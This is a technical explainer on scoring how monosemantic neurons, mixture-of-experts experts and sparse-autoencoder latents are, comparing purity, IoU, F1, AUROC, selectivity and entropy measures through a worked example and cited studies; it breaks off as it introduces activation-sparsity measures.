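# Measuring the monosemanticity of neurons, experts and sparse-autoencoder latents

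## What a unit is and what it means for it to have one meaning

A component of a neural network is monosemantic if it stands for only one concept, and polysemantic if it stands for several unrelated ones. The terms come from interpretability research, which studies the numbers a network computes on the way to its output to work out how it gets there. If one of those numbers rises when a text is about contract law and stays at zero otherwise, a researcher can treat a high value as a sign of that topic. If it also rises for cricket and closing brackets, a high value is hard to interpret on its own. Researchers have proposed many measures of monosemanticity, but they do not all measure the same thing, largely because the word covers more than one claim.

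In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) define a concept as a distinct, reusable piece of information that one can identify across contexts, such as a dog, the colour red or words of praise. They add that a concept need not have a natural human description. This makes scoring harder, because people can't collect labelled examples of a concept they can't name.

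### Neurons, experts and latents

Researchers score three sorts of component, and "unit" serves as the common word for them.

The oldest is the neuron. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, which multiplies the incoming vector $x$ by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every coordinate of the result separately:

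$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1)$$

Each coordinate of $h$ is a neuron, and its value at a given token is its activation there. The coordinate-by-coordinate step is the reason to look at neurons because, as Barez and colleagues explain, it gives the individual axes a role in the computation. In the residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, no operation singles out the axes, so a rotated set would work equally well.

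Some models replace the single feed-forward block with many parallel ones, called experts, and add a small network, the router, that sends each token to only a few of them. This is a mixture-of-experts layer. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, write its output as

$$y = \sum_i g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

where $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i(x)$ is its routing weight, which is zero for every expert the router passes over. An expert produces a whole vector, so somebody has to decide which single number counts as its activation. The routing weight looks like the obvious candidate. Herbst and colleagues reject it, because an expert can receive a token and still output something close to zero. They use the length of the vector that the expert actually adds to the residual stream, $g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert_2$. Suppose one expert gets a weight of 0.7 and outputs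 a vector of length 0.1, while another gets 0.3 and outputs a vector of length 4. By routing weight the first looks more than twice as active. By contribution the figures are 0.07 and 1.2, and the order reverses. Each expert also has neurons of its own, so the same layer offers units at two levels.

The third sort of unit is not part of the original network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that researchers train to rewrite a layer's activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give, it computes

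$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W(a - b_d) + b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat a = b_d + \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat a$ towards $a$ while keeping most of the $f_i$ at zero. Each dictionary entry is a latent. Its activation on the input is $f_i$, and $d_i$ is the direction it contributes to the reconstruction. The language model's architecture fixes the number of neurons, but whoever trains the SAE chooses the number of latents. The dictionaries that Zhang and Wang evaluated had between 4,000 and 128,000 latents.

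### Why units mix concepts

Polysemantic neurons are common. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage and colleagues, describes neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models as often extremely polysemantic, and notes that polysemantic neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 are more common in deeper layers. Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons occur in the same layer. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the term "polysemantic" only for neurons that fire for many *unrelated* features, so a neuron that fires for spaniels and terriers does not obviously qualify.

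A feature, in this literature, is a concept as the network represents it, and most work treats it as a direction in activation space. Polysemanticity is usually explained by superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, two features stored in one number. Each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent, and the stored number is $h = f_1 - f_2$. ReLU$(h)$ recovers the first feature and ReLU$(-h)$ recovers the second. This works unless both features are present, in which case they cancel and $h$ is zero. If each feature appears independently on 1 input in 100, the failure happens on 1 input in 10,000. Sharing therefore causes few errors when features are rare, but it makes $h$ harder to interpret because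 $h$ responds to two features.

Superposition and polysemanticity are different phenomena, and neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two neurons each represent one feature, and the arrangement is then rotated by 45 degrees. Each neuron now responds to both features, but the two feature directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and rotating back restores one feature per neuron. Barez and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) in which polysemantic neurons arise even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, and they treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, not an established fact.

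Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, found that small mixture-of-experts models pack fewer features into each dimension as the number of experts grows, and they call such models "more monosemantic". They explain that this means less superposition, and that neurons can stay polysemantic when the features are orthogonal but not aligned with the axes. The result is therefore not a finding about single neurons.

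Researchers introduced SAEs to undo the mixing, and many latents do look cleaner than neurons, but any particular latent may still mix concepts. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello, 2026) shows in toy data that when concepts often occur together, an SAE with a tight limit on active latents reconstructs its input better by combining them into one latent. The mixed latent is then the best solution to the training problem, so more careful training with the same objective and limit would not remove it.

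### Four claims under one word

*Learning from Emergence* (2023) notes that the field has no consensus definition of a "monosemantic" neuron, or even of an "activated" one. Researchers use "monosemantic" to make at least four different claims, which they test with different families of scores.

| Claim | Scores that test it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One concept per unit: the unit fires for this concept only | Purity, overlap and selectivity; entropy and separation; similarity of the activating inputs | Whether other units carry the same concept |
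| One unit per concept: this unit alone holds the concept | Single-unit prediction, set against prediction from several units (a partial test) | Whether a duplicate unit would predict equally well |
| One description: a short phrase fits the unit | Agreement with an automated explanation | Rare triggers that the test sample happens to lack |
| One effect: changing the unit changes one thing | Specificity of interventions | Which inputs make the unit fire |

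Most people use "monosemantic" to mean one concept per unit. The direct way to test this is to collect labelled examples and see where the unit fires. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) avoids labels by taking pairs of inputs on which a latent is active and comparing the sets of latents active on each. The reasoning is that a latent for bird wings should keep appearing alongside latents for beaks and feathers, while a mixed latent would appear with a more varied set.

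A stricter requirement is that each concept have only one unit. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) includes this in its definition, which requires a one-to-one link between a monosemantic neuron and its feature. Zhang and Wang treat it as a separate property, non-redundancy. This seems the better choice because non-redundancy depends on all the other units too, so no score computed from one unit alone can establish it. Single-unit prediction comes nearest. Herbst and colleagues train classifiers to detect a concept from a single neuron, then from 2, 4 and so on up to 64. If the extra neurons barely help, the single neuron already carries most of the information in the group, but a second neuron might carry all the same information.

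A unit can seem to fit a single description even though it responds to more than one concept. Zhang and Wang imagine a latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and on mentions of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. A random sample of text will probably contain neither, so it can't contradict a description that mentions only Socrates. Conversely, if a network uses concepts that have no human name, a unit that responds to only one concept may have no short description that fits.

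The causal claim is the one that scores based on activations cannot test. A unit might track a concept accurately without later layers using it, and every score computed from its activations would still be high. Barez and colleagues build the causal claim into their definitions. Their example of a single-concept neuron is active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and manipulating it can push the model's output towards or away from blue things. They call a neuron polysemantic only if interventions on it influence behaviour tied to both of its concepts. Shi and colleagues likewise distinguish between evidence that a feature can be decoded from a layer and evidence that the network uses it.

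### Toy models, where the features are given

Researchers can check against a known answer whether each unit represents one concept only in an artificial task whose features they made themselves. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, generated inputs from 512 features, each present with probability 1/64, so that about 8 were active at a time. They mapped these 512 values to 64 numbers with a fixed random projection and trained a small network to recover the originals. Because the network has to output the features, there is good reason to expect it to represent them.

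After training, they switched on one feature at a time at strength 1 and recorded how every neuron responded. Write $F_j$ for the input with only feature $j$ on, and $h_i(F_j)$ for the activation of neuron $i$ on it. The score of neuron $i$ is its strongest response divided by the sum of its positive responses to all features:

$$r_i = \frac{\max_j h_i(F_j)}{\delta + \sum_j \max\big(0,\, h_i(F_j)\big)}$$

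The constant $\delta = 10^{-10}$ only prevents division by zero for a neuron that never fires. Dropping negative responses from the sum matters for activation functions such as GeLU, where an inactive neuron outputs slightly negative values.

A neuron that responds 1.0 to one feature, 0.25 to another and 0 to the rest scores 1.0 / 1.25 = 0.8. One that responds equally to all 512 features scores 1/512, or about 0.002. Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if its score exceeds 0.999, so if its top response is 1.0, its responses to all other features must total less than about 0.001. They acknowledge that the exact cut-off is arbitrary, but the scores they plot for a trained network have a sharp spike at 1, so the cut-off does pick out a real group of neurons.

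The ratio doesn't show how a neuron's weaker responses are distributed. A neuron that responds 1.0 to its main feature and 0.01 to each of 25 others scores 0.8, the same as one that responds 1.0 to its main feature and 0.25 to a single other, though most people would call the faint responses noise and the 0.25 a second meaning. The ratio also doesn't measure whether each feature has only one neuron. In the network that Jermyn and colleagues trained with the highest learning rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron and 5 had two. (The neurons for the remaining 4 fell just short of the cut-off, with scores between 0.9 and 0.999.) Both neurons in each pair pass the cut-off even though they represent the same feature. Networks trained with lower learning rates reached the same loss with far more polysemantic neurons, so good performance on the task is not evidence that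 a network's neurons are monosemantic.

Toy data allow equally direct tests of latents. Mencattini and colleagues compute 1 minus the largest squared cosine between a latent's direction and the true concept directions. The result is 0 for a latent that lies along one concept and 0.5 for a latent halfway between two orthogonal ones. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, work at a larger scale, with 16,384 made-up features in 768 dimensions. They match each latent to the feature with the closest direction, then count how often the two fire together.

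The ratio can't be computed for a trained language model, because it sums over all the features and nobody has a list of them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso note that the field lacks ground-truth knowledge of the true features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise says that the true quality of an SAE can be computed only on a synthetic model. We also can't switch on a single feature at strength 1, because a real sentence has grammar, topic and tone all at once.

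Summing over a list of likely concepts instead would inflate a unit's score whenever the list omitted a feature the unit responds to. The neuron that scored 0.8 would score 1.0 if its weaker feature were left off. For this reason, every score for real networks substitutes something else for the missing features: labelled examples, similarity between inputs, a written description or a measured effect on the output. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the evidence from written descriptions depends on how finely one divides concepts, on the test data, and on the models that write and judge the explanation.

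### A worked example: unit U

The two simplest scores based on labels need only counting. Take 1,000 passages of text, 250 each on law, sport, music and medicine, and an invented unit U with these activations:

| Topic | Passages | Passages on which U fires | Strength when it fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 250 | 80 | 3 |
| Sport | 250 | 20 | 1 |
| Music | 250 | 0 | – |
| Medicine | 250 | 0 | – |

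A unit in a real model has an activation at every token, so we have to reduce its activations over each passage to a single number. One reasonable choice is the largest activation, which Herbst and colleagues use to rank text sequences for an expert. The four topics are the concept vocabulary, the list of labelled concepts we score the unit against.

The firing set is the set of inputs on which the unit's activation exceeds a chosen threshold. With the threshold at 0, which is also the rule that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use for latents, the firing set of U contains 100 passages. Purity is the share of the firing set that carries the unit's best-matching concept, here law:

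$$\text{purity} = \frac{80}{100} = 0.80$$

Coverage is the share of that concept's examples on which the unit fires:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{80}{250} = 0.32$$

In classification, purity is called precision and coverage is called recall. Either is easy to maximize alone. A unit that fires only on one law passage has a purity of 1.0 and a coverage of 0.004. A unit that fires on all 1,000 passages has full coverage of every topic but a purity of 0.25, the same as picking passages at random.

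Purity counts passages, regardless of how strongly the unit fires on each. The toy-model ratio sums activation strengths, so the match between the 0.80 here and the toy neuron's 0.8 is a coincidence. Summed over all the passages, U's activation is 240 on law and 20 on sport, so 92% of it is on law.

The coverage of 0.32 could mean that U is a poor detector of law that misses 170 passages, or that it is a good detector of something narrower, such as court rulings, for which the vocabulary has no label. The 20 sport passages are ambiguous too, because they could all be reports of disciplinary hearings. How finely to divide concepts is disputed, and the counts alone cannot settle it.

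## Purity, overlap and selectivity against labelled concepts

Four in five of the passages on which unit U fires are about law, but U does not fire on 170 of the 250 law passages. Those 170 do not affect its purity. Researchers disagree about whether they should count, and commonly used scores weight them very differently.

### Overlap between a unit and a concept

Intersection over union (IoU) divides the number of passages that are in both the firing set and the concept by the number that are in at least one of them. For U and law, 80 passages are in both, 20 are only in the firing set and 170 are only in the concept:

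$$\text{IoU} = \frac{80}{80 + 20 + 170} = \frac{80}{270} = 0.30$$

F1 is the harmonic mean of purity and coverage:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.80 \times 0.32}{0.80 + 0.32} = 0.46$$

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that F1 always equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1 + \text{IoU})$, so the two scores rank any set of units in the same order, and F1's higher value doesn't make it more lenient. Neither score depends on the 730 passages that are not about law and do not activate U.

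F1 is useful for pairing concepts with units. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) assigns each human-annotated attribute to the SAE latent with the highest F1. Matching on purity alone would be risky with a large dictionary, because a latent that fires on only one image has perfect purity if that image has the attribute.

IoU is used in this field because of *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017). They scored units in convolutional networks, which are image models in which each unit slides a filter across the picture, producing a map of activations instead of one number. They took their concepts from Broden, a collection of images labelled for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most of the labels mark individual pixels.

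The procedure treats each unit as if its job were to outline a concept. Bau and colleagues run every image through the network and mark the places where the unit exceeds a high cut-off, which they set separately for each unit. They enlarge the activation map to the size of the label mask, so that both cover the same pixels. Writing $M_k(x)$ for the region of image $x$ where unit $k$ fires and $L_c(x)$ for the region labelled with concept $c$, the score is

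$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The score is intersection over union (IoU), with both areas summed over the whole data set before the division, so a bus that fills the frame counts for more than a distant one. Each unit is scored this way against 1,197 concepts and labelled with the best-scoring one. It counts as a detector if its IoU for that concept exceeds 0.04.

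An IoU threshold of 0.04 is low. Two regions of the same size meet it when only about 8% of each overlaps the other. Bau and colleagues reply that changing the threshold changes the number of detectors but not the order in which networks rank. This is a fair defence when comparing networks, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a particular unit is a bus detector.

Bau and colleagues also showed paid raters 15 images with the most strongly activating patches highlighted, and asked whether a phrase described most of the patches. Among interpretable units in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of human-written labels. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attributed to Broden's limited stock of colour and texture concepts. The raters never saw the images on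 which a unit did not fire, so their judgements are evidence about purity but not coverage.

Bau and colleagues also tested whether it makes sense to label single units at all. They applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of that last convolutional layer. Rotation destroys no information, because a later layer could undo it, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. If concepts lay along most directions, the number should have stayed about the same. The units of this layer therefore match human concepts much better than random mixtures of them do.

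### AUROC and the class selectivity index

IoU and F1 both need an activation threshold. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) doesn't. It is the probability that a randomly chosen law passage activates U more strongly than a randomly chosen passage on another topic, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(a_{\text{law}} > a_{\text{other}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(a_{\text{law}} = a_{\text{other}})$$

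The law passage gets the higher activation whenever it makes U fire, which happens in 32% of pairs. In another 66%, U fires on neither passage. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is 0.32 + 0.33 = 0.65, where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect separation. The detector is U's raw activation, with no trained classifier.

The class selectivity index also uses the activations directly. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted it from neuroscience. They find the class with the highest mean activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and compare it with the mean over all the other classes, $\mu_{-\max}$:

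$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

U has a mean of 240/250 = 0.96 on law and 20/750 = 0.027 on everything else, so its index is

$$\frac{0.96 - 0.027}{0.96 + 0.027} = 0.95$$

An index of 0 means that the unit's average activation is the same for every class, and 1 means that it responds to only one class. The index is limited to values between 0 and 1 only if activations can't be negative. For example, with means of 1.0 and −0.5, the formula gives 3. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020), a later study that uses the same index, takes activations after the network's nonlinear step.

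*Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) also uses the name "class selectivity index", but its measure is closer to purity than to the index of Morcos and colleagues. It uses the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most, and weights each label by how strongly its image activates the neuron.

*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) applies their formula to mixture-of-experts models. It subtracts an expert's mean router probability on English tokens from its mean on Hebrew tokens, then divides by the sum of the two. The score runs from −1 to 1, and an expert counts as Hebrew-specialized above 0.1, which requires a Hebrew mean only about 22% higher than its English mean. The study repeats its analysis with cut-offs from 0.05 to 0.20, but even 0.20 requires a mean only 50% higher, which shows a preference for Hebrew but not that the expert responds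 only to Hebrew. The score also has the problem that Herbst and colleagues found with routing weights, since an expert can receive a token and contribute almost nothing.

### Why unit U gets 0.80, 0.30 and 0.95

U's purity is 0.80 because purity counts only the passages on which U fires. Its IoU is 0.30 because the denominator also includes the 170 law passages it misses. The index is higher than both because it averages over silent passages. When U fires on a sport passage, its activation is a third as strong as on law, but it is zero on 730 of the 750 passages on other topics, so its mean over those 750 is 0.027.

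Missed law passages lower U's mean activation on law passages, but the index depends only on the ratio of the two means. For U the ratio is 36, so the index is (36 − 1)/(36 + 1) = 0.95. If U fired on only 40 law passages and 10 sport passages, at the same strengths, both means would halve. The index would still be 0.95 and purity would still be 0.80, but IoU would drop to 40/260 = 0.15.

The index also depends on how many irrelevant classes the data set contains. If we added 750 passages on three new topics, all of which left U silent, the index would rise to 0.97 although U itself hadn't changed. This becomes serious with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the photograph collection on which many image classifiers are trained. Take a unit that responds equally to two classes of the same size and to nothing else. Its purity is 0.5. The second class makes up only 1 of the 999 "other" classes, so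 the index is

$$\frac{1 - 1/999}{1 + 1/999} = 0.998$$

An obviously polysemantic unit gets an almost perfect score. With only four classes, the same unit would score 0.5.

Morcos and colleagues note a different limitation: a unit that carries a little information about every class gets a low selectivity index. They therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures how much information a unit's activation carries about which class the input belongs to. The two measures can move in opposite directions. Training networks with batch normalization, a standard rescaling of activations, decreased the index and increased mutual information.

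### Supposed object detectors in image networks

The scores also give conflicting results on real units. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) applied several of them to the same AlexNet units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They ran about 1.3 million ImageNet photographs through the network, kept the 721,536 it classified correctly, and recorded 233 units in the last convolutional layer (conv5) and 4,977 in the two fully connected layers that follow (fc6 and fc7).

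They measured purity on the 60 images that activated a unit most strongly. This approximates a method from Zhou and colleagues (2015), who called a unit an object detector if its purity exceeded 0.75. They also computed the class selectivity index and a much stricter score, the share of a class's images that activate the unit more strongly than any image from another class. A unit with a strict score of 1.0 separates its class perfectly, like the hypothetical "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, which responds to one familiar person or object.

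Of the 2,239 units examined in fc7, 1,487 had an index above 0.9, but only 14 had a purity above 0.9. The highest score on the strict measure for any unit in the network was 0.08. It belonged to fc7.255, which responds to monarch butterflies and has a purity of 0.97.

Another butterfly unit, fc6.1199, has high purity but low coverage. Of its top 60 images, 59 are monarch butterflies, which gives a purity of 0.98, and its index is 0.92. But the data set contains 1,241 monarch butterflies, so at this threshold the coverage is 0.05 and the IoU is 59/1,242, also about 0.05. The unit's activation is zero on 72 butterfly images.

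Lowering the threshold recovers more butterflies but lets in other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the threshold with the highest informedness, which is coverage plus the share of other images that the unit correctly leaves out, minus 1. The butterfly unit reached a high 0.82, but nearly all the images above that threshold were of something else, because butterflies are so rare. A threshold that admits just 10% of the other images lets in about 72,000 of them, against at most 1,241 butterflies. AUROC has the same weakness because it also ignores the sizes of the two groups.

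Purity and the index could each be high where the other was low. These figures use the top 100 images instead of the top 60:

| AlexNet unit | Purity of top 100 images | Selectivity index |
|---|---|---|
| fc7.255 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| fc6.1199 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| conv5.0 | 0.77 | 0.55 |
| fc7.31 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| fc6.582 | 0.01 | 0.93 |

Unit conv5.0 meets Zhou's criterion for an object detector, and fc7.31 falls far short of it, even though fc7.31 is the most selective hidden unit in the network according to the index. The correlation between the two scores across all units was 0.38.

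Gale and colleagues made up simple cases to show how this can happen. A unit that responds to one image of a class and to nothing else has an index of 1, the same as a perfect detector. A unit that responds strongly to all ten classes, but slightly more strongly to every image of one class, has an index of 0.06 even though its top images all come from that class.

The problem with 1,000 classes also appears in real units. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second-best. One unit, fc7.0, had an index of 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans, at 14%. I would not take a high index as evidence that a unit has one meaning when it scores almost as high for a second, unrelated class.

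Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors in two other image classifiers, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. In a GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest IoU for buses, 0.11, had no buses among its top 100 images, while another unit, with an IoU of 0.08, had 58 bus images. This comparison is less clean than the one in AlexNet because the two measures used different images as well as different formulas. IoU was calculated from pixel labels in Broden, and purity from whole-image labels in ImageNet.

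Gale and colleagues conclude that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that this depends partly on how "object detector" is defined, and suggest a moderate standard. At some threshold, the unit should fire on most of the class, and most of the images it fires on should belong to the class. Any unit that meets this standard has an IoU above 1/3. Unit U does not meet it at a threshold of zero, because it fires on only 32% of the law passages.

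The evidence supports Gale and colleagues' conclusion about whole-object classes, but it is less informative about monosemanticity. They suggest that fc6.1199 responds to some unknown feature that is more frequent in monarch butterflies than elsewhere. If that feature were, for example, a particular wing pattern seen from above, the unit could have a single meaning and still fail to respond to most monarch butterflies.

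### Removing and adding labels

Oikarinen and colleagues looked for a general way to tell which scores to trust. They took a concept that matches a neuron well and damaged its labels in two ways, each of which should lower a reliable score. In the missing labels test, they deleted each label with probability one half, which makes the concept too narrow. In the extra labels test, they added labels to random inputs until the concept was about twice as large, which makes it too broad.

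They treat the neuron's firing as the ground truth and the concept as the prediction, so their "recall" is purity as used here, their "precision" is coverage, and their "inverse AUC" is the AUROC defined above.

The table below shows the results of doing the same to U's law labels. In the middle column, half the labels are removed, evenly across passages where U fires and passages where it doesn't. The next column adds 250 false law labels, spread evenly over the other topics.

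| Score | Original labels | Half removed | False labels added | Verdict of Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purity | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.87 | Fails on extra labels |
| Coverage | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.17 | Fails on missing labels |
| IoU | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.17 | Passes |
| F1 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.29 | Passes |
| AUROC | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.58 | Fails on missing labels |
| Selectivity index | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.90 | Not tested |

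Adding false labels raises U's purity, because some of them are applied to the sport passages. U's coverage stays the same when we remove half the labels, because it fires on the same share of the passages that are still labelled.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 measures by removing or adding labels. They used neurons and other units from vision and language models in eight settings, and idealized neurons that match a concept perfectly. A measure passes if its score falls by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons in every test. On real units with labels removed, IoU and F1 fell in 94% of cases, AUROC in 53% and coverage in 46%. With labels added, purity fell in no cases. Only five measures passed: IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve.

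AUROC fails when concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 1 input in 1,000 and a neuron fires on exactly those inputs. If we delete half the labels, IoU falls from 1 to 0.5, but AUROC falls only from 1 to 0.99975, because the firing inputs that lost their labels are a tiny fraction of the unlabelled inputs. The selectivity index would fall only to 0.999. Oikarinen and colleagues didn't test the index, but they found that its numerator, the difference between the two means, fails on missing labels. SAE latents are especially prone to this problem because they usually fire rarely.

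The missing labels test matters most for monosemanticity. If a neuron fires for two concepts and we have labels for only one, half the labels for what it responds to are missing. A score that hardly changes when labels are removed is therefore also a poor detector of a second meaning. At least for rare concepts, this means that coverage, AUROC and the selectivity index can't show that a unit responds to only one concept, whereas purity is sensitive to a second one.

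Purity has the opposite weakness, because with purity alone, anyone can make a mixed unit look pure by choosing a broad enough label. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on a cat and two dogs but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Its purity is 0.67 for "dog" and 1 for both "pet" and "animal". Its IoU is highest for "pet", at 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal".

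Purity remains popular partly because annotators only have to label the inputs in the firing set, whereas IoU requires labels for all the other inputs too. For a rare concept, that means paying people to check thousands of inputs that don't contain it.

Oikarinen and colleagues say that passing both tests is necessary but not sufficient for a score to be good. They also checked how well each score picked out the right concept for units whose concept was already known, many of them neurons in a classifier's output layer. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Pearson correlation got 0.88, IoU and F1 both got 0.81, AUROC got 0.76 and purity got 0.67. They suggest that scores based on a threshold lose information about how strongly a unit fires, and warn that output neurons may not be typical of hidden ones.

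IoU is the safer choice for deciding which label fits a unit best, but it is a weaker measure of monosemanticity because it can't distinguish a narrow unit from a mixed one. A unit that fires on 75 of the 250 law passages and nothing else has an IoU of 0.30. So does a unit that fires on all 250 law passages and 583 others. The first might well have one meaning, while the second almost certainly doesn't detect law. Reporting purity and coverage separately distinguishes the two cases.

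### Latents that respond to a single word

Some SAE latents can be assessed without separate concept labels because they fire on just one vocabulary item and its variants, such as "river" and "River", and the text shows which token is present. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million latents in five language models, treats these latents as the extreme end of the monosemantic range and reports that they have high purity and a large gap in activation. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, extend the analysis to 3.9 million latents in six models and give exact definitions.

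Both measures use the 20 tokens that activate a latent most strongly. Lexical purity is the share of those 20 places that the most frequent word takes up, ignoring capital letters. The gap ratio compares the two highest activations, $v_1$ and $v_2$:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{v_1 - v_2}{v_1}$$

If "river" fills 14 of the 20 places and the two highest activations are 10 and 6, the lexical purity is 0.70 and the gap is 0.40. Cho and colleagues count a latent as single-token if its purity is at least 0.6, its gap is at least 0.3 and its top token is a complete word.

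The gap is the weaker of the two measures. If the same word holds the top two places, the formula compares the word with itself, so a latent that responded equally strongly to every "river" would have a gap of 0. Cho and colleagues also report that in random lists of 20 activations, 1 in 100 would have a gap above 0.77, so a gap of 0.3 is not unusual by chance. They rely on the criteria in combination.

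In GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, 364 latents met all three criteria. Another 3,863 failed only the complete-word rule, so that rule removed over 90% of the candidates, though it is unrelated to how many meanings a latent has. Cho and colleagues give the prevalence as 1.48%, but they divide by the 24,576 latents in one layer. As a share of all 294,912 latents in the model's 12 layers, it is about 0.12%. About 91% of the single-token latents are in the first layer, where the network has done little to combine words with their context.

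On average, 92% of a single-token latent's activation falls on its top token, against 34% for other latents. Cho and colleagues accept that this difference follows largely from how they selected the single-token latents. Better evidence comes from the directions the latents write into the reconstruction, which played no part in the selection. These directions are more similar to one another among single-token latents (mean cosine 0.103) than among the rest (0.022).

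A high lexical purity doesn't guarantee a single meaning. A latent that fires on every "bank", whether the word means a riverbank or a financial institution, has a lexical purity of 1. The measure also covers only the 20 places where the latent fires most strongly, so it can't show whether the latent fires on most occurrences of its word or what it does at weaker activations.

Both studies report that single-token latents are about 46 times as common in GemmaScope, a set of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, as in LlamaScope, a set for Meta's Llama models. Part of this difference comes from the measure. Cho and colleagues explain that LlamaScope's SAEs were converted from one activation rule to another after training, which changed the distribution of their activations. As a result, almost no LlamaScope latents qualify as single-token under the test based on gap and purity. When they searched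 instead for latents whose directions closely match the embedding of one token (the vector with which the model first represents it), they found 2,872 in the SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B. All of them fired on their expected token at least once in a sample of 4,096 text sequences.

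## Entropy and separation of activation distributions

Purity depends only on a unit's best-matching concept. Unit U's firing set contains 80 passages about law and 20 about sport, so its purity is 0.80, and it would still be 0.80 if those 20 passages covered several topics. Entropy would change, because it takes into account every concept's share of the firing set. Confusingly, though, researchers use "entropy" and "sparsity" for different properties: the mix of concepts on which a unit fires, the unevenness of its activation across inputs, and the separation between its activations on different concepts. A unit can score perfectly on one of these and as badly as possible on another.

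### The mix of concepts in the firing set

Write $p_c$ for the share of the firing set that carries concept $c$. The concept entropy is

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c$$

It is 0 bits when every passage in the firing set has the same label, and $\log_2 k$ bits when $k$ labels are equally common. For U,

$$H = -(0.8 \log_2 0.8 + 0.2 \log_2 0.2) = 0.72 \text{ bits}$$

The maximum entropy for four topics is 2 bits. Raising 2 to the power $H$ gives an effective number of concepts, which is easier to picture. For U this number is $2^{0.72} = 1.65$, between one topic and an even split between two.

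If we weight the passages by activation instead of counting them, law's share rises to 0.92 and the entropy drops to 0.39 bits, or 1.31 effective concepts. Weighting makes sense if we care more about where U is strongly active, but counting is more suitable if we plan to treat any firing of U as a sign of law.

Entropy can score a unit as more polysemantic when its stray passages look like noise than when they suggest a second meaning. Suppose that U's 20 stray passages were spread over the other three topics, with 7 on sport, 7 on music and 6 on medicine, instead of all being on sport. Purity would stay at 0.80, but entropy would rise to 1.04 bits, or 2.05 effective concepts. Most people would call the scattered passages noise and would suspect a second meaning if all 20 were on sport.

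Entropy also shares two weaknesses with purity. A unit that fires on a single passage has an entropy of 0, even if it might fire on other topics in a larger collection. Entropy also depends on how many passages each topic has. If 97% of the passages were about law and 1% about each of the other topics, a unit that fired at random would have an entropy of about 0.24 bits, well below U's. Researchers have also computed entropy over tokens instead of topics, including in networks with random weights, but a low token entropy means only that the unit fires on few different tokens.

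### Units that fire rarely

The second group of measures describes the activation values themselves and ignores the labels. Three common ones are the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income; lifetime sparseness, which comes from neuroscience; and kurtosis, a general measure of how heavy the tails of a distribution are. For activations $a_1, \dots, a_n$ with mean $\bar a$, they are

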